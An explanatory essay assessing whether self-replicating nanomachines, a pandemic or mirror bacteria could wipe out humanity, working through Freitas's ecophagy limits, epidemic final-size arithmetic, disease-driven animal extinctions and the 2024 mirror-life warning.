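The fear owes much of its force to a short calculation. Suppose a replicator weighs 10^−15 kilograms, about as much as a bacterium, and copies itself every 1,000 seconds. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimates that all living things contain 1.1 × 10^15 kilograms of carbon. The number of doublings, n, that the replicators would need to match this is given by

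2^n = (1.1 × 10^15) / 10^−15 = 1.1 × 10^30

so n is just under 100, and the whole process takes just under 28 hours. If there were only half as much living carbon, the replicators would need 99 doublings, or about 27 hours. Nearly all the damage comes at the end. Ten doublings before the finish, less than three hours away, the replicators would have used only a thousandth of the carbon.

Bacteria show why this is a poor forecast. The fastest divide every 15 to 20 minutes, so by the same arithmetic they could use up all living carbon in 25 to 33 hours. They haven't done so in billions of years because they run out of food, get eaten, or land somewhere too cold or too dry. Drexler's figure of 1,000 seconds is also an estimate for a manufacturing system, which would not have to break down living things for material. The figure isn't necessarily too low, since Freitas thinks a machine designed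 only to copy itself might do it in 100 seconds, but nobody has built anything that could test it.

### What the sum leaves out

The replicators would first have to spread. They would take about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point if they moved at the average speed of the wind. Freitas calculates that a million evenly spaced starting points would cut this to 40 minutes, but someone would have to deliver machines to each point.

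They would also need energy. Freitas estimates that building a kilogram of diamondoid machinery would likely take 100 megajoules. A typical square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter, which contains 2.3 kilograms of carbon. Turning that carbon into machines would take 230 megajoules, but burning all 10 kilograms would release only about 100. Sunlight provides at most 10 megajoules per square metre in a day, so even perfect solar panels would need about two weeks to make up the difference. This calculation underestimates the time needed, because it counts the same carbon as both fuel and building material.

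Some ingredients are scarce too. Drexler's designs are 4 to 8 per cent sulphur by weight, but the human body, which Freitas uses as a guide to living things in general, is only 0.2 per cent sulphur. Getting enough sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times longer, or about 47 days instead of 28 hours. A different design might need less sulphur, so this is a weaker limit than energy.

Freitas considers waste heat the most restrictive limit. He calculates that if the machines gave off 100 megajoules for every kilogram they built, and completed the last doubling in 1,000 seconds, the Earth's surface would reach about 1,700°C and the material they were consuming would burn. To keep the warming to about 4°C, which he thought people would notice straight away, the machines would have to take about 20 months to finish.

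These figures seem too reassuring even on Freitas's own assumptions. He appears to count 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, although less than a quarter of that matter could become machines and the last doubling would build only half of the machines. Correcting for this cuts the 20 months to a little over two. The 28-hour version still fails, because it would heat the surface to about 900°C.

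Much more efficient machines could escape this limit. Drexler claims that building a kilogram of machines might in theory take as little as 0.1 megajoules, and Freitas accepts that the last doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in living things. But he knows of no design that could achieve this efficiency. Even after billions of years of evolution, plants and other photosynthetic organisms use about 38 megajoules to capture a kilogram of carbon.

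Finally, the copies have to work. Freitas estimates that a basic replicator would contain at least 70 million atoms. If it misplaced one atom in a million, the average copy would have 70 mistakes. For half the copies to be perfect, it could misplace only about one in 100 million. Some mistakes would be harmless, and a machine might be able to detect and correct others, but working faster would produce more heat, which makes mistakes more likely. Drexler calculates that a molecular force sensor that gives a wrong reading 0.2 per cent of the time at room temperature would do so 3 per cent of the time at about 230°C.

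Freitas concludes that people keeping careful watch could detect every scenario he examined in time to respond. This is fairly convincing for machines that consume the whole biosphere, but killing people would take a far smaller mass of machines. One gram for each person on Earth comes to about 8,200 tonnes, which a single replicator could reach in only 73 doublings. Making them would release less heat than the Earth receives from the Sun in a hundredth of a second.

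The machines in Yudkowsky's story are closest to what Freitas calls "gray dust", airborne replicators that run on sunlight and build themselves from the air. Freitas thinks they would be very difficult to make, since they could use almost nothing but carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, but he does not rule them out. He estimates that each copy would take 1,000 to 10,000 seconds, so 73 doublings would take 20 hours to eight days. The machines' heat would not be a useful way to detect them, so people would have to sample the air.

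If self-replicating nanomachines could be built, people would need a defence against them. Freitas and Merkle think one should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop, and that a ban on research would mainly hold back responsible researchers. Bill Joy objected to their idea of a protective "nanoshield". A defence that depends on equally advanced nanotechnology would not help if only the attacker had it.

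### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The most famous critic of Drexler's proposal was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs. In 2001, he argued in Scientific American that a machine could not control a chemical reaction atom by atom. He said it would need a finger for every atom near the reaction, and the fingers would not all fit because they are made of atoms themselves. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would often bond to the finger and could not be released.

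Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living things, don't hold every atom separately, and neither would his tools. A tool would bring one reactive group to one place, and the surrounding solid material would keep everything else still.

Drexler and Smalley argued again in Chemical & Engineering News in 2003. Smalley said that a tool able to guide a reaction would have to be very much like an enzyme. Enzymes need water, he argued, so such a machine could make only the kinds of things living cells make. Drexler answered that his machines would work in a dry vacuum, without enzymes. Smalley still thought that pushing two molecules together would seldom produce the reaction the engineer wanted.

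Drexler was right that Smalley had attacked a design Drexler hadn't proposed. But a better version of the sticky-fingers objection still stands, because any tool that bonds to its cargo has to release it at the right moment. Titotal describes a computer study from the 2000s in which a tool tipped with germanium, a metal-like element related to silicon, was meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. In four out of five simulated attempts, it pulled the pair off again. In a later, more detailed simulation it succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

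Neither Smalley nor Drexler had experimental evidence that could settle the matter. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council found no experimental results from which to reliably predict whether such manufacturing was feasible, and it recommended doing the experiments.

### The plan and the missed dates

Scientists can already move single atoms. In 1990, researchers at IBM reported spelling the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which they slid across a surface with the needle of a scanning tunnelling microscope. This microscope detects atoms by the tiny electric current that flows between them and the needle. Xenon atoms stick to a surface only weakly, so the researchers had arranged atoms without joining them into a solid structure. In 2003, another team used purely mechanical force to remove and replace chosen silicon atoms, which form strong bonds.

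The Nanofactory Collaboration wanted to build a working nanofactory. It said it would have to learn how to build with diamond by mechanosynthesis, how to assemble the resulting parts, how to do this in millions of places at once, and how to design the machines. According to titotal, it expected to achieve the first three by 2023 and to have factories on sale by 2030. By 2023 it had achieved none of the three.

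In 2023 Titotal went through the group's publications and found that, as far as he could tell, all were theoretical or computational. The largest study analysed 65 reaction sequences and nine tools by computer. Only one team in the group, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, did experiments, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond surfaces turned out to be so hard to image that only one group in the world had ever managed it, and without an image experimenters can't tell whether the atoms have landed. Moriarty's team moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch.

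The missed dates are weak evidence that the factory is impossible, because very few people were working on it. The group valued its efforts at about $200,000 a year until 2007 and $800,000 a year for the next three years, and thought it needed between $1 million and $5 million. The trouble with diamond is more informative, because years of calculations about the best tool had not prepared the group for an obstacle that experimenters found within months. Titotal called the field "fairly dead" and guessed that, at the current rate of research, molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all.

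### Carbon on silicon

The field has revived since then. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with funding from the Canadian government, has done some of what titotal said nobody had managed. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its papers, and *Mechanosynthesis*, a newsletter article, connects the experiments to their two decades of theoretical work.

In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the tip of the needle are arranged, so their reactions are hard to repeat. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes how the company reversed the setup. It used the probe's flat silicon end as the building site and placed custom-made molecules upright on the surface below. Each molecule acts as a needle for imaging the site and a tool that can react with it. The team used these molecules to remove chosen hydrogen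 atoms reliably.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then added carbon to silicon. They covered the silicon with hydrogen, removed the hydrogen from two atoms where they wanted to build, and brought a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms close to them. With the voltage at zero, they moved the silicon and the molecule together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until a bond formed, then pulled them apart. The carbon stayed on the silicon in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. They also made chains of four carbon atoms by bonding a second pair to the first. Their largest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms.

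The success rate fell as the structures became more complicated. Building two four-atom chains side by side took four steps, which worked 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time. An attempt from scratch would therefore produce both chains about 70 per cent of the time.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the "sticky fingers" problem. On bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. Otherwise it usually pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The team then replaced the tool's single germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. They used it to cut a pattern about ten atoms in size and to correct a mistake. Chemists can evidently control which bond breaks, at least for these reactions, by choosing the right tool and preparing the surface.

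Smalley was wrong if he meant that nobody could build strongly bonded structures this way without something like an enzyme in water. Titotal's description of the field as nearly dead is also out of date, though the company built on silicon, and nobody has yet demonstrated placing carbon on diamond. The evidence comes from preprints by people who work or have worked for the company, which hopes to sell the technology. It has filed patents and keeps the data private, though it will consider academics' requests for access.

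A replicator is a very long way off. *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)*, a 2025 proposal by Merkle, Freitas and a colleague, describes a single electronic switch made of 7,694 atoms, and nobody has built even that. Building a replicator of 70 million atoms would require an error rate of about one in 100 million, compared with 3 per cent in Cowie's best step. Even the 163 successes without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. Placing 70 million atoms at one per second would take more than two years, and a method that takes a new picture after every small movement is far slower than that.

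The experiments also took place in an ultra-high vacuum. Cowie's team worked at −269°C, and Blue's new tool also worked at −196°C. The microscope is far larger than what it builds, and it can't build any part of itself. A free-living replicator would have to do the same kind of chemistry with equipment the size of a bacterium, in warm, damp air full of molecules that react with its tools.

### Machines against cells

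Yudkowsky argues that self-replicating nanomachines would easily outclass living things. He says "static cling" holds cells together at their weakest joints, while strong chemical bonds hold diamond together throughout. He thinks evolution never made diamond machinery because, unlike an engineer, it can't change several parts at once.

In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, the blogger bhauth replies that strong bonds don't necessarily make a strong material. Diamond splits along flat planes, and large pieces contain flaws. Weight for weight, a big diamond may be no harder to pull apart than strong wood. Spider silk can be stronger than steel of the same thickness. Evolution has also produced rotating motors, such as those that drive bacterial tails.

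These are good corrections, but they matter less for very small machines. A commenter on the post pointed out that large objects are weaker than their bonds mainly because cracks spread through them, and that a carefully built microscopic part could come much closer to its theoretical strength. Strength may not be very important either, since bacteria have always killed people, and their bodies are held together in the way Yudkowsky describes.

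Bhauth's objection about how diamond grows is more damaging. Adding carbon to diamond requires molecules so reactive that they would attack most things they touched. Making them takes extreme conditions and equipment much larger than a cell. Enzymes routinely join carbon atoms, but they rely on nearby chemical groups to stabilise the reaction, and a carbon atom already bonded to three others leaves little room for those groups. A reader suggested some possible ways to build diamond but agreed, after an exchange with bhauth, that it would be very hard.

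This counts against the step from proteins to stronger materials in Yudkowsky's story. The Canadian results don't show that this step is possible, because the company used a full-sized microscope and a vacuum chamber to do what bhauth says enzymes cannot.

Cells also need their weak bonds. An enzyme has to grip a molecule, change shape and let go, and at body temperature it can do this only if some of its bonds give way easily. Water carries the ingredients and stops the parts from clumping. A machine that operated outdoors and used whatever material it found would face the same problems, and the more of them it solved as cells do, the more it would resemble one. Freitas, who wants molecular manufacturing to succeed, doubts that early versions would use energy much more efficiently than enzymes do.

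Cells may therefore be close to the best that warm, wet chemistry allows, but another commenter on bhauth's post argued that something near an optimum can still lose to a competitor. The native birds of Guam were well adapted to their island, but brown tree snakes that arrived by ship wiped out most of them because the birds had no defences against them. A replicator could win without being stronger or more efficient than every living thing if it were different enough that nothing could stop it. That is a reason to worry about unfamiliar replicators in general, but it doesn't make diamond ones any easier to build.

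### Engineered organisms instead

Some defenders answer doubts about diamond machines by saying that heavily engineered bacteria would do just as well. This version of the threat is much more plausible, because cells already copy themselves, feed themselves and survive outdoors, and biologists already know how to change them. An attacker would not have to wait until someone could place 70 million atoms without a mistake.

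But the reply gives up most of what made nanotechnology a useful example. Yudkowsky could imagine machines that reached everyone and struck at once. An organism needs food it can digest and temperatures it can survive, and other organisms may eat it. It would also face billions of varied human immune systems. If it spread from person to person, it would have to keep reaching new people after the survivors had started to avoid one another.

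## Whether a disease could kill every human

A disease that passes from person to person needs new people to infect, and fewer of them are left as it spreads. This is the main reason even a very contagious and deadly disease would probably leave survivors. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people would escape infection in an epidemic without knowing anything about the microbe that causes it.

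### How many people an epidemic would miss

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. If R0 is 3, one case leads to three more, then nine, then 27. This can't continue for long, because more and more of the people each case meets have already caught the disease. Once two-thirds of the population has had it, each case infects only one other person on average. After that the epidemic shrinks, though it still infects many more people before it ends.

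A short equation gives the total. If z is the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, then

z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives this as follows. In a population of N people, zN catch the disease, and each passes it on R0 times on average, counting transmissions to people who have already had it. There are therefore an average of R0·z transmissions per member of the population. If they fall at random, the chance that a person receives none is exp(−R0·z). The people who receive none are the ones who never catch the disease, so this chance must equal 1 − z.

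Because z is on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value and correct it. With R0 = 3, a first guess that everybody catches the disease (z = 1) gives 0.950 on the right-hand side. Putting 0.950 back in gives 0.942, repeating the step gives 0.941, and the answer settles at about 0.940. So about 94 per cent of people catch the disease and the other 6 per cent, some 490 million, never do.

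Even if the disease killed everyone who caught it, it would still miss those 490 million people, as long as R0 was 3.

With R0 = 5, the equation predicts that only 0.7 per cent of people, or about 57 million, would escape infection, and the number falls steeply as R0 rises further. So the equation can't show by itself that a disease would spare enough people to continue the species. It also omits most of the factors that make the last people hard for a disease to reach.

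### Where the equation goes wrong

The equation assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but some people have far more contacts than others. They tend to catch a disease early and then stop spreading it, because they have recovered or died, and the people who remain have fewer contacts. More people therefore escape infection than the equation predicts for the same R0. If half of humanity had three times as many contacts as the other half, R0 were still 3 and people otherwise met at random, about 19 per cent would escape instead of 6, and nine-tenths of them would belong to the half with fewer contacts.

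People also differ in how many others they infect. *Beyond R0* points out that R0 was between 1 and 2 for both the 1918 influenza and Ebola in West Africa in 2014, yet Ebola infected only about a thousandth as many people. Better medicine and public health explain part of the difference. But most people with Ebola infected nobody, while a few infected more than ten others. An outbreak that depends on a few people is more likely to die out by chance early on. If it gets past that stage in a well-mixed population, though, this unevenness doesn't change how many people are eventually infected.

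The assumption that people carry on as normal is the least believable one for a disease that kills nearly everybody who catches it. *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics* simulates an epidemic in which each early case would infect 1.8 others if nobody changed their behaviour. At that rate, the equation leaves about 27 per cent of people uninfected. When people in the simulation reduced their contacts modestly, about 48 per cent escaped infection. People who saw whole towns dying would presumably reduce their contacts much more, but the disease would spread again if they went back to normal while it was still around.

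Some of the equation's other assumptions make it too optimistic. It describes a single epidemic in which nobody catches the disease twice. If immunity faded, or if the disease survived in animals and later returned, people who had escaped or recovered would be at risk again. People fleeing infected cities might carry the disease to villages it would otherwise not have reached. The equation also ignores hunger and disorder, which could kill many people who never caught the disease. The figure of 490 million is therefore not a forecast, and the true number could be lower.

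### The last survivors

If a disease killed 99.99 per cent of humanity, the 820,000 people still alive would not be a random sample. Many would have survived because they lived far from anyone else, had unusual immune systems, or had isolated themselves when they heard the news.

Suppose the last 820,000 people lived in 820 communities of 1,000 each, and each community had only a 1 per cent chance of keeping the disease out. If those chances were independent, about eight communities would escape on average, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 3,800. The chances would not be independent, since one supply ship might call at many islands, and a disease that got past one community's precautions would probably get past similar precautions elsewhere. But to kill everyone, the disease would have to reach communities as different as an Arctic village and a submarine crew.

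Communities that are not already isolated need time to cut themselves off. If cases doubled every three days without slowing, a disease would take about 69 days to go from 1,000 cases to 8.2 billion. That is long enough to close a harbour if people understand the threat and the disease has not already come ashore, but they may not understand it quickly. Adalja, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens*, note that people at first mistook the 2014 Ebola outbreak for cholera, which delayed the response by months.

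Natural resistance is harder to count on, because nobody can be sure that anyone would resist an entirely new disease. If one person in a thousand could survive it, 8.2 million people would live even if it reached everybody. MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, suggest that an exceptionally lethal disease would reduce an animal species to a few widely scattered or immune individuals, then die out for lack of hosts. They think a single outbreak could conceivably wipe out a species only under the most extreme conditions.

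The evidence on whether disease can cause extinction comes from animals. There is no comparable evidence about humans, because neither the Black Death nor the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas came close to killing everyone. The RAND team could not rule out disease as a route to human extinction, but thought isolated communities would be the main obstacle.

### What disease has done to other species

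Disease has seldom been the known cause of an animal or plant extinction. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, cite a survey that attributed 31 of 833 extinctions to disease, just under 4 per cent. They think the true share is higher, because disease is easy to miss once a species has gone and often acts together with other causes such as habitat loss.

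In the simplest models, a disease can't wipe out its only host. As the animals become scarcer, they meet less often, and below a certain density the disease dies out before they do. Real species sometimes survive very large losses. According to *Pathogens and planetary change*, the saiga antelope survived an outbreak in Kazakhstan in 2015 that killed 60 per cent of all saiga, and a different disease two years later that killed 80 per cent of those in Mongolia.

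The rule has important exceptions. A population that is already small can lose its last members by chance, which is one reason so many of the known cases come from islands. A disease can also keep killing a rare species if it has a reservoir, meaning another species or a part of the environment where it persists. New infections then keep coming from the reservoir, however few of the victims remain.

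Disease may have wiped out both native rat species on Christmas Island, which covers only 135 square kilometres in the Indian Ocean. Both were abundant in 1887. Black rats arrived by ship in 1899, and observers soon saw sick native rats crawling along the footpaths. By 1908 both native species were apparently extinct. A parasitologist who visited at the time blamed a blood parasite that black rats carry and usually survive.

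A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, tested 21 museum specimens for the parasite's DNA. They found it in six, including native rats collected after the black rats arrived, but not in three native rats collected earlier. This fits the theory, but the three earlier rats all belonged to one native species and the later native rats all belonged to the other. The researchers therefore could not show that either species had been free of the parasite and then caught it, and they could not test how deadly it was to animals that no longer exist. Adalja's team treats the case as an extinction caused by disease, which is more definite than the evidence allows.

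Amphibians have suffered the worst recorded loss of species to disease. A fungus that people spread around the world, largely through the amphibian trade, causes a skin disease called chytridiomycosis. In *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019) estimated that the disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of them presumed extinct in the wild. The fungus persists in water and in species that tolerate it, so it can keep infecting a vulnerable species until no individuals are left.

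Other researchers dispute the count. Lambert (2020) and 13 co-authors tried to regrade the strength of the evidence for each species from the published data. More than half of their grades differed from the original ones, and many species dropped to the lowest grade, which meant the only evidence was an expert's opinion. Scheele and colleagues stood by the figure of 501 in *Response to Comment* (2020), saying that their critics had relied on four columns of a table and ignored much of the evidence in 454 references. McCallum's team cites the original study but gives the number of extinctions as more than 70 instead of 90.

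There was reason for caution even before this dispute, because Heard, Smith and Ripp (2011) found in *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* that researchers had confirmed the disease in only 14 per cent of the species officially listed as at risk from it. But both sides agree that the fungus has done terrible harm. They disagree about how many species it has harmed, and which ones. If the higher figures are right, the most destructive wildlife disease ever recorded has wiped out about one in 85 known amphibian species, and fewer than a fifth of those whose decline it contributed to. Species with large ranges suffered less, although the researchers point out that extinction is also easier to confirm in a species that lived in only one small area.

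Humans are much more like the saiga than the Christmas Island rats, because they are very numerous and live almost everywhere. The comparison with frogs is more worrying, because humans share diseases with other animals, but people can find out where a disease is coming from. Adalja and colleagues remark that humans, unlike the Christmas Island rat, can protect themselves from the insects that carry a disease or move somewhere else.

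### Catastrophe takes much less

A disease could do catastrophic damage without coming close to killing every human. Adalja's team at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security studied what it called global catastrophic biological risks, sudden disasters involving biological agents that governments and the private sector together could not control. The team focused on naturally occurring microbes. It reviewed the scientific literature, interviewed more than 120 experts and discussed its findings with many of them at a meeting in 2017.

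The study found that a catastrophe would not require a very high death rate. The closest modern example was the 1918 influenza, which by the study's figure killed about 2.5 per cent of the people who caught it. If a disease that deadly infected 94 per cent of people today, it would kill about 190 million and leave eight billion alive. That would be one of the worst disasters in history, but it would barely affect humanity's chances of survival.

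The researchers also advised governments not to rely on fixed lists of dangerous microbes. Officials based these lists on old weapons programmes and recent outbreaks, so they leave out anything nobody has encountered before. The researchers expected little practical protection from projects costing over a billion dollars to catalogue as many of the world's viruses as possible, since most of those viruses can't infect humans. They thought doctors would learn more by identifying exactly what had infected seriously ill patients, who often don't get a precise diagnosis.

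Some of the experts thought that human failings would matter more than the microbe's traits. In 2017, war made a cholera outbreak in Yemen far worse, and a hurricane in Puerto Rico caused severe shortages of intravenous fluids because so many of the factories that made them were there. A disease that a well-run society could contain might therefore become a catastrophe in a badly prepared one. This is a good reason to expect a pandemic to be worse than its R0 and death rate suggest, but a much weaker reason to expect extinction, because the most isolated communities depend least on distant hospitals and factories.

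### Whether a deadly disease must spread badly

People often say that a disease can't be both extremely deadly and extremely contagious, because it would kill its hosts before they could pass it on. The usual argument starts from a formula for R0, which *The adaptive evolution of virulence* gives as

R0 = βS / (μ + ν + γ)

Here βS is the rate at which one case infects others. The terms in the denominator are the rates at which infections end, through death from other causes (μ), death from the disease (ν) or recovery (γ). If ν rises and nothing else changes, R0 falls.

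Suppose that nobody dies of other causes, and that each infected person infects 0.3 others a day and recovers after ten days on average, so R0 is 3. If the disease also killed people as fast as they recovered, half of those infected would die, the average infection would last five days, and R0 would be 1.5. If it killed them nine times as fast as they recovered, 90 per cent would die, R0 would be 0.3, and the outbreak would soon end.

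Biologists long thought that diseases would always evolve to become milder. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* reports that experiments never confirmed this as a universal trend. In work that *Death is overrated* describes as hugely influential, Roy Anderson and Robert May argued that natural selection favours the diseases that spread best, which need not be mild. A microbe's growth inside the body can both harm the host and help the microbe infect more people. The theory describes a trade-off in which greater virulence, or harm to the host, can speed transmission but also shortens the infection, because the host dies sooner.

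The theory's prediction depends on how transmission changes with virulence. If each increase in virulence brings a smaller gain in transmission than the one before, an intermediate level of virulence spreads best. If the gains don't shrink, the theory predicts that a disease will become as virulent as it can. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* lists several studies that support the basic idea of a trade-off, but *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* notes that few studies have tested the shape of the relationship. The trade-off theory is therefore reasonable and has some good evidence, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

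The textbook example is myxomatosis, a disease that people deliberately released in Australia in the mid-twentieth century to control invasive rabbits. *Virulence evolution of a salmonid virus following a host jump* recounts that it devastated the rabbits in the early years and settled at an intermediate virulence after several decades. Australia still has plenty of rabbits, which suggests that a deliberately released disease might not wipe out a widespread species. The death toll could still be high, because evolution towards a milder disease over decades would come too late for most people in a pandemic that lasted a year or two.

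People who worry about engineered diseases argue that the history of natural diseases does not limit what someone could design. Natural selection favours microbes that leave more copies of themselves, and killing the host is at most a by-product. Someone who wanted to kill people would be looking for something that natural selection has not favoured. Nielsen's point about Ice-9 applies here too. If something has not arisen by chance, that is only weak evidence that nobody could design it.

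This is a strong objection to the argument that extinction by disease is impossible because it has never happened. But a designer would avoid only some of the limits on natural diseases. A designed disease would still run short of people to infect, and anything that shortened its infections would still reduce its spread unless something else made up for it. Natural selection would also act on the disease as soon as it began to spread. Versions that spread better would replace the original, whether or not they were as deadly, and the designer could not control which versions did so.

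However well the design worked, it would not bring a remote island any closer or stop the islanders from turning ships away.

All these limits are weaker for an organism that can spread without people. Some scientists fear that mirror bacteria could grow and spread in soil and water, in which case a shortage of human hosts would not make them die out.

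## Mirror bacteria, a danger identified before anything was built

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) argued that nobody should make mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. The article appeared in *Science*, supported by a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors, who included two Nobel laureates, reasoned from what biologists already knew, so their warning is the best real test so far of whether people can find a catastrophic danger without building anything.

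### Left and right hands

Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed versions that are mirror images of each other, a property called chirality. Living things almost always use left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars. The molecules in our bodies often can't grip the opposite version, just as a left-hand glove doesn't fit a right hand. People can taste mirror glucose but can't digest it. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026), it was once patented as a calorie-free sweetener but cost too much to produce.

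In a mirror bacterium, every molecule of this kind would be the opposite version. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not turn an ordinary bacterium into one, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once. The absence of mirror bacteria over billions of years is therefore not evidence that they couldn't survive.

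Chemistry works equally well in mirror image. According to the technical report, a mirror bacterium on its own should grow just as fast as an ordinary one if its food had no handedness. But it would interact differently with other living things, which recognise one another largely by the shapes of their molecules. Viruses, which kill more bacteria than anything else does, reproduce by getting the cells they infect to read their genes, and a mirror bacterium could not read those genes. Microbes that eat bacteria would have trouble digesting a mirror one. Human immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit particular molecules, and most of those receptors would not fit the mirror versions.

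Animals and plants rely on shape in much the same way, so they would be in danger too. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". That would be a global catastrophe, but they did not claim that every human would die.

### How certain the argument is

The claim about viruses is the most certain. Jack Szostak, one of the Nobel laureates, told Harvard Magazine that he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" of that claim (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025). He also predicted that mirror bacteria would escape the immune system completely or almost completely, but that is harder to establish because the immune system has many parts.

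Chemists have been making mirror molecules for decades, so biologists have been able to test some of the argument. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, describe an experiment in which a piece of mirror DNA was still readable after a year in pond water, while ordinary DNA lasted only a day. Mirror drugs also tend to provoke a much weaker immune response than ordinary ones. These results support the idea that living things struggle to attack mirror molecules, but they don't show that a mirror cell would thrive, since it would also have to feed itself and survive heat, cold and drying out.

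Cooper and Sweere also compare infection by mirror bacteria with two inherited disorders that each disable part of the immune system. At least 40 per cent of patients with these disorders die, even with aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables. But these patients catch ordinary microbes, some of which are good at clinging to human tissue and invading it. A mirror microbe's mechanisms for doing this would probably fail, because they also depend on shape. Cooper and Sweere reply that bacteria often enter through cuts and other breaches, and that a microbe no human body could clear might do harm through its numbers alone.

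Some defences would still work. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026) points out that a few natural bacteria have outer coats containing right-handed amino acids. A vaccine based on one such coat produced antibodies that helped immune cells swallow the bacteria. Nobody knows whether the working defences could make up for those that failed. They might if they act independently, but if each needs a signal from the one before, a single failure could disable several.

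In 2024, the evolutionary biologist Vaughn Cooper told the Guardian that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections "that would spread without check". In the 2026 primer, he and Jolien Sweere, who works for a fund set up to study the risk, mostly write about what mirror bacteria "could plausibly" do. This more cautious wording fits the evidence better. Michael Kay, a biochemist who helped to write the warning, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk.

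### Whether they would find enough to eat

The greatest uncertainty is whether mirror bacteria could find enough food. They could not use most of the sugars and amino acids that ordinary bacteria live on. Some simpler nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary bacteria can live on several of these alone, but mirror bacteria would probably still grow more slowly than ordinary bacteria.

Slow growth would not necessarily stop mirror bacteria. Suppose that in a pond, every 1,000 ordinary bacteria produce 500 more each day and lose 500, of which viruses and predators kill 400. If mirror bacteria escaped those viruses and predators but grew at 30 per cent of the normal speed, every 1,000 would produce 150 a day and lose 100. Their numbers would rise by 5 per cent a day and double in about two weeks. At 15 per cent of the normal speed, they would produce 75 and lose 100, so they would die out.

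This invented example leaves out competition. In *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues modelled what would happen if mirror organisms entered an existing ecosystem. They concluded that unsuitable nutrients and competition from established life would severely limit an invasion. Ordinary bacteria also eat the nutrients that have no handedness, and because they have plenty of other food, they could stay numerous while using up almost all of the shared supply.

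A commenter on the annotation site Hypothesis replied that the team's own models allow an invasion once they include deaths from predators and attacks by other microbes. Mirror bacteria would avoid most of these deaths. The commenter is right that this matters, because viruses and predators keep ordinary bacteria scarcer than their food supply would allow, which leaves some food for a competitor they can't kill. But the models still give a good reason to doubt that mirror bacteria would spread everywhere. The bacteria might do well in a nutrient-rich gut but starve in the open ocean.

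Biologists could narrow this uncertainty without making a mirror organism. Cooper and Sweere suggest studying how well ordinary bacteria grow and adapt on mirror nutrients, since by symmetry they are in the same position as mirror bacteria on ordinary nutrients. Adaptation could favour mirror bacteria over their predators, because any mutation that let the bacteria use more of the available food would help them from the first day, whereas predators would face little selection pressure to adapt until mirror bacteria were already common.

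If mirror bacteria became established, nobody could expect to remove them. A few existing antibiotics should still work, and chemists could make mirror versions of others, but antibiotics normally rely on the immune system to finish clearing an infection. The technical report considers releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria but, in a passage Hanks quotes in The Debrief, finds "little realistic prospect" that this would avert the harm.

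Mirror bacteria might therefore reach people whom an ordinary pandemic would miss. Islanders can turn ships away, but they can't stop ocean currents and animals from bringing bacteria ashore. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an online essay, suggests that if mirror bacteria overran the world, the best case might be that humans survive with a small number of species they need. Their survival would depend on continuing to make medicines and protect crops, which would be very hard if civilisation had collapsed.

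### How far away they are

When the warning appeared, the J. Craig Venter Institute said in a press release that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. Two of the warning's authors later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. *The story of mirror life* (2025), in New Scientist, gives a range of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be hard. *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (2025), in The Scientist, reports an estimated cost of about half a billion dollars.

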